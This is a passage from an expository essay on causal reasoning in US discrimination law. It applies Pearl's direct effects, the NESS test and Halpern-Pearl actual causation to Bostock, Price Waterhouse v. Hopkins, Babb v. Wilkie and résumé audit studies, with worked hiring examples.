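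The number that a single plaintiff needs is the probability of necessity, here the chance that a rejected woman would have been hired if she had been a man. In Pearl's general definition, everything the attribute affects changes along with it. For Beth, that probability would be 1, because as a man she would have had more experience. For a disparate-treatment claim, we should keep the woman's own qualifications and change only how the employer treats her:

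PN = P(hired if treated as a man with qualifications z | woman with qualifications z, rejected)

In the earlier hiring example, the employer hires 80% of qualified men, 50% of qualified women and 20% of unqualified applicants of either sex. Suppose that there is no confounding and that being a woman never helps an applicant. The results for 100 female applicants are:

| | Qualified | Unqualified | All |
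|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Hired | 20 | 12 | 32 |
| Rejected | 20 | 48 | 68 |
| Rejected, but hired if treated as men | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Probability of necessity | 0.6 | 0 | 0.18 |

If the employer treated the 40 qualified women as men, it would hire 32 of them. These would include the 20 it already hires and 12 of the 20 it rejected, so the probability that a rejected qualified woman would have been hired if treated as a man is 0.6. For a rejected unqualified woman, the probability is 0, because the hiring rate for unqualified women would not change. The employer's average natural direct effect of −18 points is the same whichever woman sues, so the court cannot use it alone to decide whether she should win.

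On these figures, only the qualified woman meets the "more likely than not" threshold of 0.5. A woman who could not show whether she was qualified would fall short, as the unqualified woman does, because her probability would be 0.18.

These verdicts do not depend on the assumption that being a woman never helps. Without that assumption, some of the 20 qualified women who were hired might have been rejected if treated as men. More of the rejected women would then have been hired in their place, so the probability for a rejected qualified woman could be from 0.6 to 1. For an unqualified woman, it could be as high as 0.25, which is still too low. The assumption that there is no confounding matters much more. If the qualified men also had better, unrecorded references, some or all of the 30-point gap between qualified men and women might not be due to bias.

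The threshold can also produce odd results across a group. If all 20 rejected qualified women sued with no other evidence, all 20 would win, although only 12 of them were rejected because of bias. Suppose instead that the employer hired 65% of qualified women. It would reject 14 of the 40, and 6 of those 14 would have got jobs if the employer had treated them as men. Each woman's probability of having been rejected because of bias would be 0.43, so all 14 would lose, and the employer would pay nothing for the 6 jobs.

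Real plaintiffs usually have more evidence than hiring rates. A woman's sex either was the reason she didn't get the job or made no difference, and the 0.6 measures only how strongly the evidence supports her claim. An interviewer's note that she would soon leave to have children would raise the figure, and a poor interview score would lower it if the score was unbiased.

### Attracted to men, or to the same sex

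Pamela Karlan, who represented Bostock and Zarda, asked the justices to imagine a man and a woman who each tell their employer that they have just married a partner named Bill. An employer who objects to gay employees would fire the man and keep the woman. *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, by Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman, describes this example as the centre of Karlan's argument.

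With two possible sexes and two possible objects of attraction, such an employer would decide as follows:

| | Attracted to men | Attracted to women |
|---|---|---|
| Man | Fired | Kept |
| Woman | Kept | Fired |

Gorsuch compared a man attracted to men, such as Bostock, with a woman attracted to men. This holds the attraction fixed and changes only the employee's sex. The woman would have kept her job, so Bostock's sex was a but-for cause of his dismissal. For Stephens, Gorsuch compared two employees who identified as women and were identical except that one's sex at birth was male and the other's was female.

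The employers said that the comparison changed Bostock's orientation as well as his sex. They proposed holding his attraction to the same sex fixed, which meant comparing him with a woman attracted to women. The county would have fired her too, so on that comparison his sex made no difference.

Both comparisons describe the same employer making the same decisions. Let S be a person's sex, T the sex to which that person is attracted, and O whether the two match. Any two of these determine the third, so we cannot change S without also changing T or O. We therefore cannot follow Gorsuch's instruction to change one thing at a time for all three variables.

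Whether sex has a direct effect under Pearl's formulas depends on how we draw the graph. If the decision depends on S and T, and we hold T fixed, sex has a direct effect. If we add O as a mediator, with arrows from S and T to O and from O to the decision, the effect of sex is entirely indirect. The choice between age and pension status made the same difference in the Eastleigh swimming case.

Justice Samuel Alito, in a dissent that Justice Clarence Thomas joined, accused the majority of choosing a comparison that favored its conclusion. He wrote that, to an employer who objects to homosexuality, a gay man and a straight woman differ in more than sex. He pointed out that the gay man and the lesbian whom such an employer would fire are of different sexes and are attracted to different sexes. They share an attraction to their own sex, and he inferred that this was the real reason for firing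 them.

Alito's best example is an employer who never learns an applicant's sex. For years after 1964, the US military asked people who wanted to enlist whether they were homosexual, and rejected those who were. An official could apply that rule from the answer alone, without knowing the applicant's sex. Alito asked how anyone could intentionally discriminate against a person because of a characteristic without knowing whether the person had it. The employees' lawyer had conceded at the hearing that such a case might not be sex discrimination.

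Gorsuch replied that applicants cannot decide whether to tick the box without considering their own sex, and that nobody could write instructions for it without using words such as "man", "woman" or "sex". He compared it with a single box for applicants who are Black or Catholic. An employer who rejected everyone who ticked that box would break the law even without knowing which description applied to each applicant. Alito made the good point that everyone who ticks the "Black or Catholic" box has a characteristic that Title VII protects, whereas ticking a box for homosexuality does not reveal whether the applicant is a man or a woman.

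Gorsuch's stronger argument concerns an employer who hires only men as mechanics and only women as secretaries. The employer rejects a woman who applies to be a mechanic, but would have hired a man with the same qualifications. The employer could object that this comparison also changes whether the applicant defies traditional roles. Holding that fixed means comparing her with a man who applies to be a secretary, and the employer would reject him too. The employer's reasoning is the same as in Bostock's case, and nobody would accept it as a defence.

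This example also weakens Alito's point about ignorance. An application form could have a box for people seeking work that the other sex usually does. An employer could reject everyone who ticked it without knowing their sex, but it would still have kept women out of the workshop because they were women.

If employers could hold any variable fixed, they could hide almost any discrimination, just as Anna's employer could have hidden its bonus for men in their interview scores. To prevent this, a court needs a rule against holding fixed anything whose definition includes the protected attribute. Under this rule, a court could hold fixed experience or attraction to men, which can be defined without mentioning the person's own sex, but not sexual orientation, defiance of traditional roles or a score that includes the men's bonus.

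That rule supports the majority and is a sensible safeguard against evasion, but it does not follow from the meaning of "cause". It would also make a person's sex a but-for cause in cases where many people see no discrimination. For example, if we hold the choice of bathroom fixed, an employer who disciplines a man for using the women's bathroom would not have disciplined a woman. Gorsuch left bathrooms and dress codes for future cases. He noted that Title VII covers only differences in treatment "that injure protected individuals". A court cannot tell from a causal comparison alone whether a separate bathroom injures anyone.

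### Does the test need a theory of discrimination?

Eyer (2021), in *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, argues that the but-for test should be the core of discrimination law. Eyer contends that courts have long confused disparate treatment with conscious intent, and have developed technical rules that let judges dismiss cases without asking whether the employer would have treated the plaintiff differently if the protected trait had been different. Eyer's earlier research found that dismissals before trial made up 86% of litigated outcomes.

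Under Eyer's approach, the judge or jury would decide from all the evidence whether the outcome would, more likely than not, have been different if the person's race or sex had been different. The plaintiff would not have to identify a particular culprit or prove a conscious motive. Eyer would apply the same test to legislation, asking, for example, whether politicians would have passed a voter identification law if most of the people it was likely to disenfranchise had been white. That question changes the racial makeup of a whole group, as in the second model that the Oklahoma grandfather clause required.

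Many civil rights lawyers think the but-for standard is too weak and prefer the motivating-factor standard. Eyer signed a brief arguing this in 2013. *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law* argues that much of the opposition comes from the mistaken belief that a but-for cause must be the sole cause. This is correct, and the paper is also right that the but-for test would reach unconscious bias. Its claim that the Supreme Court has already adopted this principle is less certain, because Gorsuch also wrote that disparate treatment must be intentional.

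Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann (2022), in *Supreme Confusion About Causality at the Supreme Court*, think the test cannot define discrimination at all. They argue that the answer depends on which alternative world a court imagines, and that a court cannot choose one without first deciding how employers ought to treat people. The disagreement between Gorsuch and Alito is their main evidence. (Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects the counterfactual model more generally, an objection that turns on how society constructs race and sex.)

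They contrast the Court's test with tort law, from which it supposedly comes. Suppose a driver doing 65 miles an hour in a 25-mile-an-hour zone hits a child on a crossing. Whether the speed caused the injury depends on which speed we compare it with. At 70, the driver would probably still have hit the child, and at 25 the car would have stopped in time. A court uses 25 because the driver had a legal duty not to exceed it. The court replaces the defendant's wrongful conduct with lawful conduct and asks whether the injury would still have happened. In discrimination cases, the Supreme Court instead imagines the plaintiff with a different sex or race, and treats a different outcome as proof that the defendant acted wrongfully.

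Dembroff and Kohler-Hausmann would reverse the order, so that a court first decides whether a policy was discriminatory and then asks whether it caused the plaintiff's loss. For the first step, they suggest looking at whether the policy acted on or reinforced harmful social meanings or hierarchies of race or sex. Judges would have to state their moral assumptions openly, though they could still disagree about them. Alito, for example, denied that hostility to gay people has historically been part of a project to subjugate either men or women.

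Alito's dissent is good evidence for their criticism. Lower courts have held that firing someone for marrying a person of another race is race discrimination. An employer could argue that it would fire both a Black employee with a white spouse and a white employee with a Black spouse, so changing the employee's race while holding the mixed marriage fixed makes no difference. Alito accepted that this is race discrimination, but because hostility to such marriages was part of a system that treated Black people as inferior. He therefore relied on history rather than the but-for test to choose his comparison.

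The criticism is too broad if it means that the test never gives a clear answer. Anna's experience and interview score do not depend on how we define her sex, and no one in her case would need a theory of social hierarchy to see that the bonus kept her from getting the job. The comparison still rests on a moral judgement, because the law has to decide to hold her experience fixed. But courts settled that long ago for ordinary disparate-treatment claims.

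Berman and Krishnamurthi criticise Bostock on different grounds. They think the result was probably right for gay employees, but that Gorsuch could not derive it from the text of the statute. They argue that "because of" an employee's sex means "by reason of" it, and that an employer who fires gay men and lesbians alike acts by reason of their orientation. In their view, a gay man should be compared with a gay woman. They find the ruling for transgender employees easier to defend on the text.

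Berman and Krishnamurthi also examine two surveys that might seem to support Gorsuch. In one, by James Macleod, 60% of respondents said firing a man for being gay was clearly or probably discrimination "because of his sex". In the other, by Kevin Tobia and John Mikhail, 53% agreed. Berman and Krishnamurthi distrust the second survey because many respondents seem to have been confused. In one scenario, an employer fires Mike after saying gay employees are bad for business. When asked what would have happened if Mike had been a woman married to a man, 36% said the employer would still have fired her.

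Some of those people may have answered carelessly. Even if none did, a split of 53 to 47 is poor evidence that the phrase has one ordinary meaning. The split undermines both Gorsuch's claim that the text is unambiguous and Alito's claim that it plainly excludes gay employees.

Libby's case is a good reason not to treat every but-for cause as discrimination, but it does not show that Bostock was wrong. Libby's politics affected only the time of arrival, and the restaurant's rule would have been the same if political parties did not exist. In contrast, no one can state the county's alleged rule against gay employees without comparing an employee's sex with someone else's. Berman and Krishnamurthi can still reply that the county did not think of itself as acting against men. But an employer who sincerely believed that everyone should do the work traditional for their sex might not think of itself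 as acting against women, and a woman who wanted to be a mechanic would still win her case against that employer.

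## Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins: discrimination as a motivating factor

The employers in Bostock accepted that they had fired people for being gay or transgender. More often, an employer has several reasons, including a lawful one that would have been enough by itself. If an employer rejects a woman partly because of her sex but would have rejected a man with the same record, her sex is not a but-for cause of the rejection. Pearl's direct effect is then zero, but Title VII still makes the employer liable. That rule developed from a lawsuit by Ann Hopkins, a senior manager at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse.

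### Hopkins's candidacy

Hopkins had worked in the firm's Washington office for five years when its partners proposed her for partnership in 1982. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's 1989 opinion, she was the only woman among that year's 88 candidates, and 7 of the firm's 662 partners were women. The firm admitted 47 candidates, rejected 21 and put 20, including Hopkins, on hold for a year. Her office later refused to propose her again, and she resigned and sued.

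Hopkins had played a key role in winning a $25 million contract with the State Department. The trial judge, Gerhard Gesell, found that no other candidate that year had a comparable record of winning major contracts. But she was harsh with staff. Both supporters and opponents described her as overly aggressive and impatient, and partners had advised her to improve long before her candidacy. Gesell found that the firm had not invented these complaints, and that her conduct gave them "ample justification", a phrase the Justice Department quoted in its brief.

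Of the 32 partners who commented on Hopkins, 13 supported her, 8 opposed her, 3 recommended putting her candidacy on hold and 8 said they did not know enough to judge. One called her "macho". Another thought she "overcompensated for being a woman", and a third suggested "a course at charm school". Thomas Beyer, the partner who explained the decision to her, advised her to "walk more femininely, talk more femininely, dress more femininely", and to wear make-up and jewellery.

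Susan Fiske, a social psychologist, testified that stereotypes had probably also influenced comments that did not mention sex. For example, some partners who hardly knew Hopkins had criticised her fiercely, and one wrote that the staff universally disliked her. Fiske thought stereotyping was likely because Hopkins was the only woman among the candidates and the evaluations were subjective, but she admitted that she could not be certain about any single comment.

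Hopkins was the only woman among 88 candidates, so nobody could have estimated an average direct effect from that year's decisions. Comparing her with individual men was also inconclusive, because Gesell found that the men the firm had admitted despite poor interpersonal skills had other strengths that she lacked. He concluded that stereotyped comments had played a part in the decision, but he could not say that she would have become a partner without them.

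### The 1989 ruling

The Supreme Court had to decide who should lose when nobody knows what the firm would have decided if it had not considered Hopkins's sex. The lower courts had required the firm to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision. Six justices agreed that the firm had to prove this, but said it needed to show only that the same decision was more likely than not. The Court sent the case back to be decided under that standard.

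The six disagreed about the reason. Justice William Brennan, writing for four of them, argued that the words "because of" in Title VII do not mean but-for causation. He considered sex a motivating factor if the employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of the decision and answering truthfully, would have included sex. He gave the example of two forces acting on an object, each strong enough to move it by itself. Under the but-for test, neither force caused the movement, which he thought absurd.

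Justice Sandra Day O'Connor thought that "because of" does mean but-for causation, but that Hopkins had proved as much as she could. She compared Hopkins to someone sitting outside the meeting room who hears partners make sexist remarks on their way in, then learns from one of them on the way out that her sex was a major reason for her rejection. O'Connor reasoned that the firm had created the uncertainty about causation by relying on Hopkins's sex, so it should have to resolve it. She would have required direct evidence that sex was a substantial factor before placing this burden on an employer.

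Justice Anthony Kennedy's dissent exposed a weakness in Brennan's argument. Under Brennan's rule, an employer was not liable if it proved that it would have made the same decision without considering sex. An employer can prove this when two reasons are each sufficient, so it would win in the example of the two forces. Brennan had therefore rejected the but-for test as a definition but kept it as a defence. Kennedy added that moving the burden of proof changes the result only when the evidence is evenly balanced. If there is a 40% chance that sex made the difference, the plaintiff loses whoever has the burden.

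Gesell again found a violation when the case came back to him. The firm appealed once more, and in 1990 an appeals court upheld the finding in an opinion by Judge Harry Edwards. Hopkins became a partner the following year.

### What Congress changed

In 1991 Congress added a provision to Title VII, 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(m), under which an employer breaks the law if a protected attribute was "a motivating factor for any employment practice", even if other factors also motivated it. An employer can no longer defeat the claim by proving that it would have made the same decision without considering the attribute, but this proof limits what the plaintiff can recover. Under 2000e-5(g)(2)(B), the court can then declare that the employer broke the law, order it to stop and award some legal fees, but it cannot award damages or order the employer to hire, promote or reinstate anyone.

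| What the court finds | 1989 ruling | 1991 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sex was not a motive | No liability | No liability |
| Sex was a motive, but the employer proves the same decision | No liability | Liability, without damages or a job |
| Sex was a motive, and the employer fails to prove the same decision | Liability, with full remedies | Liability, with full remedies |

Some courts kept requiring the direct evidence O'Connor had called for until Desert Palace v. Costa in 2003. A Las Vegas casino had fired Catharina Costa, the only woman in her job at its warehouse, after a scuffle with a male colleague, but had only suspended him for five days. She challenged her dismissal, and the Supreme Court unanimously held that circumstantial evidence can be enough for a motivating-factor claim. The EEOC then withdrew the parts of its 1992 guidance that had called for direct evidence.

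The justices did not extend the motivating-factor standard to other kinds of claims. In Gross v. FBL Financial Services (2009), they held that a worker suing a private employer for age discrimination must prove but-for causation, and that the burden never passes to the employer. Congress had also amended the age-discrimination statute in 1991, but had not added a motivating-factor provision. In University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar (2013), the Justice Department argued that Title VII's motivating-factor provision covered employees punished for complaining about discrimination. The Court disagreed and required but-for causation for those claims, as it later did for Section 1981 claims in Comcast. An employee who blames a dismissal on race, age and an earlier complaint may therefore have to meet two standards in one lawsuit.

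In *Cause and Effect in Antidiscrimination Law* (2020), the law professor Hillel Bavli writes that appeals courts disagree about which standard applies to disability claims. Bavli describes the result as a maze and blames both standards for it.

### Why the standard has helped few plaintiffs

Charles Sullivan, another law professor, argued in 2020 that the motivating-factor provision had not revolutionised Title VII litigation. The remedies explain much of this. A plaintiff who proves a discriminatory motive but loses on the same-decision defence gets no damages, so a lawyer who works for a share of the damages gets nothing either. The court may order the employer to pay the plaintiff's legal fees but does not have to. In Sheppard v. Riverview Nursing Center (1996), a jury found that a woman's pregnancy had been a motive for laying her off, but that the employer would have laid her off anyway.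 A federal appeals court set aside her award of fees and told the trial judge to weigh how little she had won.

Plaintiffs with strong evidence also have a reason to avoid the provision. If a jury considers only whether sex made the difference, the plaintiff either gets full relief or loses. If jurors are asked whether sex was a motive and then whether the employer would have made the same decision anyway, they can compromise by answering yes to both, which leaves her with a declaration but no damages. Bavli suggests that the limits on relief may discourage lawsuits and so weaken deterrence, but leaves the question open.

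These are reasons to expect few such verdicts, but they don't show how many there have been. The provision may matter more before trial, because some courts let a plaintiff reach a jury with evidence of a discriminatory motive, without first discrediting the employer's lawful reason.

### The abrasive candidate

Suppose a firm rejects every candidate who is a woman and every candidate who is abrasive. Let x be 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, let a be 1 for an abrasive candidate and 0 for anyone else, and let y be 1 for a rejection. The rule is:

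y = 1 if x = 1 or a = 1; otherwise y = 0

| | Abrasive | Not abrasive |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | Rejected | Rejected |
| Man | Rejected | Admitted |

For a woman who is not abrasive, sex has a direct effect, because a man with the same manner would be made partner. For an abrasive woman, the direct effect is 1 − 1 = 0 and the probability of necessity is also zero, because an abrasive man would be rejected too. But if the partners relied on both her sex and her manner when they rejected her, her sex was a motivating factor, and the firm is liable under the 1991 Act.

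This woman would not have become a partner in any case, so the court will not award her the lost pay. The direct effect therefore roughly indicates which remedies she can have, but her claim depends on the firm's reasons.

Even for remedies, the law does not exactly match Pearl's formula, which compares a woman with a man, while the same-decision defence compares the actual decision with one in which sex played no part. Suppose an aggressive woman needs 60 points and has earned 59 on merit, and the partners take two points from aggressive women but give two to aggressive men. She gets 57 points but would get 61 as a man, so her sex has a direct effect. If the partners had ignored sex, she would have had 59 points and still failed, so the firm could prove the same decision and avoid paying damages.

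Pearl's controlled direct effect does detect the firm's objection to women. If we set every candidate's manner to "not abrasive", the firm rejects the woman and admits the man. But it also detects bias that the employer never acted on. In the earlier example, an employer requires a licence and immediately discards an unlicensed woman's application. She has not lost out because of her sex, even though the controlled direct effect for licence holders is large.

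### Points deducted for age

Measuring an earlier outcome can also give a non-zero effect. Noris Babb, a pharmacist at a veterans' hospital in Florida, complained that managers had taken away a designation that made her eligible for promotion, denied her training and reduced her holiday pay because of her age. A separate age-discrimination provision for federal agencies requires that personnel actions be "made free from any discrimination based on age".

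The Supreme Court's *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020) illustrates the provision with two candidates for a promotion. Employee A, who is 35, scores 90 on lawful criteria, and Employee B, who is 55, scores 85. The employer deducts five points from everyone over 40, which leaves B with 80, and promotes A. Without the deduction, A would still have been promoted, with a lead of five points.

| | Treated as 55 | Treated as under 40 | Direct effect of age |
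|---|---|---|---|
| B's final score | 80 | 85 | −5 points |
| B's promotion | No | No | None |

The Court held that this employer violates the provision. Justice Samuel Alito, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that "based on age" describes the discrimination, not the personnel action. Age must therefore be a but-for cause of the difference in treatment, but it need not be a but-for cause of the final result. An employee in B's position can ask for an order that stops the deductions, but she cannot recover lost pay unless she would have been promoted without the deduction. The vote was 8–1, according to SCOTUSblog's *Babb v. Wilkie*.

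Pearl's formula fits this ruling well if the outcome Y is the final score, but not at all if Y is the promotion. How the formula applies to Ginsburg's example in Comcast, a lender who demands extra reference letters from Black borrowers, also depends on which outcome Y represents.

However, the analyst cannot pick just any variable that shows an effect of age. In another of the U.S. Supreme Court's examples, a subordinate recommends the younger of two candidates partly because of the older candidate's age. The manager disregards the recommendation and decides independently. Age has a direct effect on the recommendation, but the recommendation has no effect on the decision, so the employer does not violate the provision.

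A score that the manager does use can be biased against the employee who wins the promotion. If B had scored 96 before the deduction, she would have finished with 91 and beaten A, even though she lost five points because of her age. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that the majority's standard would cover such an employee. Bavli agrees, arguing that deducting points is misconduct but that causation has to connect misconduct to a harm. This objection is good if losing a promotion is the only harm, but if the statute also gives employees a right to fair consideration, the deduction is itself a harm.

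Price Waterhouse did not score its candidates, but its Policy Board read the partners' comments closely before putting Hopkins on hold, so an analyst could treat the comments as the outcome. A partner probably would not have told an equally brusque man to walk more femininely, so her sex had a direct effect on that advice. Hopkins proved her case in much this way, by showing that sex had shaped some of the comments and that the board had relied on them without rejecting the biased ones.

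### Necessary parts of a sufficient set

Tort lawyers have long had a similar problem. Two people each carelessly start a fire, the fires merge, and a lodge burns down. Either fire alone would have destroyed the lodge, so neither is a but-for cause, yet few people would excuse both fire-starters.

Richard Wright, a tort scholar, proposed to solve this with the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without it. Each fire passes because it forms a sufficient set by itself. If there are three fires and it takes any two of them to destroy the lodge, each fire passes because it is a necessary member of a sufficient pair.

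Under this test, the abrasive woman's sex is a cause of her rejection, a result the direct effect misses. Her sex and the firm's objection to women form a set of conditions sufficient for rejection, whatever her manner, and without her sex the set would not be sufficient. Her manner is also a cause, as part of another sufficient set.

The test is harder to apply to the deduction for age. B had 85 points and A had 90, so B would have lost even without the deduction. To make the deduction necessary, we have to describe B's original score more loosely, as "below 95", which is still true. With the deduction, a score below 95 guarantees that B loses to someone with 90 points, and without the deduction it does not. But "below 95" is also true of a candidate who scored 10, so under the test the deduction would be a cause of that candidate's defeat too.

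Bavli proposes that courts use NESS in place of both the but-for and the motivating-factor standards. A judge or jury would fill in a table like the one for the abrasive candidate, and would find causation if sex made a difference in either column. In Pearl's notation, the condition is:

f_Y(female, z, u_Y) ≠ f_Y(male, z, u_Y) for at least one value of z

This is the controlled direct effect for one person, except that z need not be that person's own value. The condition alone would make employers liable to unlicensed drivers, so the article adds an exception for what it calls preemption. Discrimination is not a cause if a lawful factor had already decided the outcome and the employer's perception of the applicant's sex could not have affected that factor. The exception covers a missing driving licence but usually not a manager's opinion that a man was better qualified, because the applicant's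 sex may have influenced that opinion.

The exception for preemption is hard to reconcile with the article's conclusion about Babb. Bavli finds that the deduction passes the NESS test because it would have decided the promotion if the two candidates had started with equal scores. But A's five-point lead came entirely from lawful criteria, which B's age could not affect, and it was enough to decide the promotion. The exception therefore seems to apply, which would mean that the deduction was not a cause. The difference from the missing-licence case is that the employer went on to use B's age, but that is irrelevant under the exception.

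Under the proposal, a plaintiff who proved NESS causation could recover damages even if the employer would have made the same decision, but the court could reduce them. One suggested method averages the effect of sex across performance levels. In the article's example, a firm pays men $32 an hour for strong performance and $26 for weak performance, and pays women $24 and $16. The average difference is $9 an hour, which the court could award to a woman who performs weakly. But she would have earned $26 as a man with the same performance, so she has lost $10 an hour, which is the ordinary direct effect. The $9 figure also depends on what the firm pays women who perform better than she does. For a promotion that only strong male performers receive, the same method would give her half of the lost pay, although she would not have been promoted even if she were a man.

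### Halpern and Pearl on actual causes

Pearl also worked on this problem with Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University. They used structural equations to define an actual cause, meaning an event that caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion. The versions of their definition differ in ways that affect a case like this.

Under their 2005 definition, an event is a cause if changing it would change the outcome when the analyst sets some other variables to chosen values, which may differ from the actual ones. As a safeguard, the outcome must stay the same under those settings if the event stays as it was, including when variables on the path from the event to the outcome keep their actual values. For the abrasive woman, the analyst sets her manner to "not abrasive". The firm would then reject her as a woman but admit her as a man, so her sex is a cause.

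Halpern's modified definition of 2015 lets the analyst hold other variables fixed only at their actual values. If Hopkins's manner stays abrasive, changing her sex would not make her a partner. Changing only her manner would not either, but changing both would. The cause is therefore the combination of her sex and her manner, and her sex is part of that cause. A court could treat part of a cause as sufficient for liability and reach the same verdict as under the 2005 version.

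Both versions deal well with the unlicensed driver if the graph includes the steps of the decision. Suppose the employer checks the licence first and considers sex only if the applicant is licensed. The graph then needs a variable for the result of each check. The employer rejected the unlicensed woman at the first check and never reached the second, so neither definition counts her sex as a cause or as part of one. This result improves on that of the controlled direct effect, and it holds whether or not sex could have influenced the first check.

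The deduction for age is more problematic. Under the 2005 definition, the analyst can suppose that B's original score was 92. She would lose 87 to 90 with the deduction and win without it, so her age counts as a cause. The same argument works for a candidate who actually scored 10, as it did under NESS.

Under the 2015 definition, age is not even part of a cause. The definition excludes any element that the combination does not need, and a higher original score would have been enough by itself, since 96 less 5 is 91. But if the highest possible score had been 94, no original score could have made up for the deduction, and B's age would have been part of the cause. Whether an employer discriminated should not depend on the top mark in its scoring system.

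### The reason in the employer's mind

All these definitions refer to facts about the candidate, steps in the procedure and the result. A motive is a state of mind, and two employers can make identical decisions with different motives.

Two hypothetical partnership boards would each reject every woman and every abrasive man. An abrasive woman applies to both. The first board discusses only her manner and rejects her for it. The second discusses her manner and also agrees that it does not want a woman. The boards have the same f_Y, so every direct effect is the same for both, including the controlled effect, and Bavli's table does not distinguish them either. But sex was a motive only for the second board, so only that board is liable under the 1991 Act.

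The analyst can add a variable for the reasons the board relied on. In the second firm, changing the candidate's sex would then remove one of those reasons without changing the result. This makes the model fit the statute, but most of the analysis takes place outside the model, because somebody has to establish the board's reasons from remarks, notes and testimony before the graph can include them.

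It is also hard to say when a thought becomes a motive. O'Connor pointed out that decision-makers always notice a candidate's race and sex, and that a reference to "a lady candidate" would not show that they had relied on her sex. Bavli imagines an interviewer who thinks about an antisemitic stereotype the whole time he is talking to a Jewish applicant for a driving job, but rejects him only because he has no licence. Bavli argues that the motivating-factor test is not a test of causation and leaves jurors only intuition for deciding such cases.

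The test is meaningful even though Bavli is right that it does not measure a difference in outcomes, because people distinguish between noticing a fact and treating it as a reason. The interviewer in this example did not treat the applicant's religion as a reason. The distinction will be unclear in some cases, but replacing the test with NESS would change what the law forbids. An employer would be liable for how it would have treated a better candidate instead of for the reasons it acted on.

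### Stereotypes without intent

The opposite mismatch arises when sex changes a decision and nobody intends it to. Suppose a partner rates candidates' harshness from 0 to 10 and votes against anyone who gets 6 or more, but unknowingly rates women two points higher than men for the same behaviour. A woman whose conduct deserves a 5 gets a 7 and a negative vote, while a man who behaves the same way gets a 5 and a positive vote. Her sex has a direct effect on the vote if the analyst holds fixed her conduct rather than the partner's rating of it. But if asked for reasons, the partner would truthfully answer that the woman was too harsh.

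Sex was therefore not a motive by Brennan's definition. But Brennan also wrote that an employer who acts on a belief that women must not be aggressive has acted on the basis of sex. People can hold such a belief without being aware of it. Gesell's findings were ambiguous in the same way. He found that the partners' comments and Fiske's testimony did not prove an intentional discriminatory motive, but he held the firm liable because it had consciously given effect to comments that came from stereotypes.

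Courts have divided over whether unconscious bias counts as disparate treatment. In Thomas v. Eastman Kodak (1999), a Black employee who was laid off blamed biased performance evaluations. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that disparate treatment includes evaluations distorted by unthinking stereotypes, whether or not the employer meant to consider race. Burroughs, in the Harvard case, regarded any effect of implicit bias as unintentional and therefore not enough. O'Connor's opinion in Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust (1988) instead allowed disparate-impact claims against subjective promotion decisions, partly because the law might otherwise fail to reach subconscious stereotypes.

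In 1995, the law professor Linda Hamilton Krieger argued that a plaintiff should only have to prove that group membership helped cause the decision, not intent. Eyer's but-for theory and Pearl's formula lead to a similar result. Amy Wax, another law professor, replied in 1999 that employers have no reliable way to detect or prevent unconscious bias, so making them liable would do little to reduce it. Wax addresses deterrence, but she does not explain why the rejected woman should bear the loss instead of the firm. Firms can also at least use written criteria and ask partners who barely know a candidate not to comment.

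Proving that stereotypes affected a decision is harder. Kennedy complained that Fiske had found stereotyping in words such as "overbearing" and "abrasive" without meeting Hopkins or knowing whether the words were accurate. An unbiased partner could have used the same words. In 2011, the Supreme Court gave no weight to similar expert testimony in a proposed class action by women who worked for Wal-Mart. Their expert testified that stereotypes made the company's decisions vulnerable to bias, but could not say whether they had determined 0.5% or 95% of those decisions. To show a direct effect, the expert would have needed evidence of how the same managers judged the same conduct in men.

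The two mismatches can also coincide. Suppose a woman's conduct deserves a 7, but the biased partner gives her a 9 and votes against her. The partner would also have voted against a man with a 7, so her sex did not change the vote, and the partner never consciously considered it. Pearl's formula shows an effect only if the outcome is the rating rather than the vote. The woman can win under the motivating-factor standard only if the court accepts that a person can have a motive without knowing it.

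## Résumé experiments: what is changed when race is changed

Ann Hopkins could not show how the partners at Price Waterhouse would have judged a man who behaved exactly as she did. Researchers can make this kind of comparison when employers judge applicants on paper. They write résumés, randomly assign each one a typically Black or typically white name, send them to employers and count the replies.

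Résumé experiments change the name and keep the qualifications the same, so they seem to measure Pearl's direct effect. But Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu argue that no experiment can isolate an effect of race, because nobody can change race without changing something else.

### One résumé under two names

In 2004 the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They sent fictitious résumés to employers who were hiring, and résumés with white names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black names. A better résumé also helped applicants with white names more than applicants with Black names, according to the summary in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025). Later research has been on a larger scale,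 including a 2022 study of discrimination among large US employers by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters.

*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) describes how Bertrand and Mullainathan chose the names. They used birth certificates to find names that were much more common in one group, then surveyed people about which race they associated with each name. They dropped disproportionately African American names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that respondents did not recognise as such.

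The researchers assign the names at random and write the qualifications themselves, so the design avoids the hidden confounding and untestable assumptions that complicate the analysis of real hiring records. Many social scientists therefore read the gap in callbacks as the direct effect of race. *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (Phenomenal World, 2019) links this reading to Pearl's use of the sentence from Carson's case.

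The size of that effect depends on which résumés the researchers send. These made-up callback rates show why:

| | White name | Black name | Effect of a Black name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary résumé | 24% | 18% | −6 points |
| Strong résumé | 36% | 22% | −14 points |
| Half of each kind | 30% | 20% | −10 points |
| 80% ordinary, 20% strong | 26.4% | 18.8% | −7.6 points |

The first two rows are controlled direct effects, one for each kind of résumé. A natural direct effect averages them, weighted by how common each kind is among real applicants. Experimenters choose their own mix of résumés, so their average matches the natural direct effect only if that mix is realistic.

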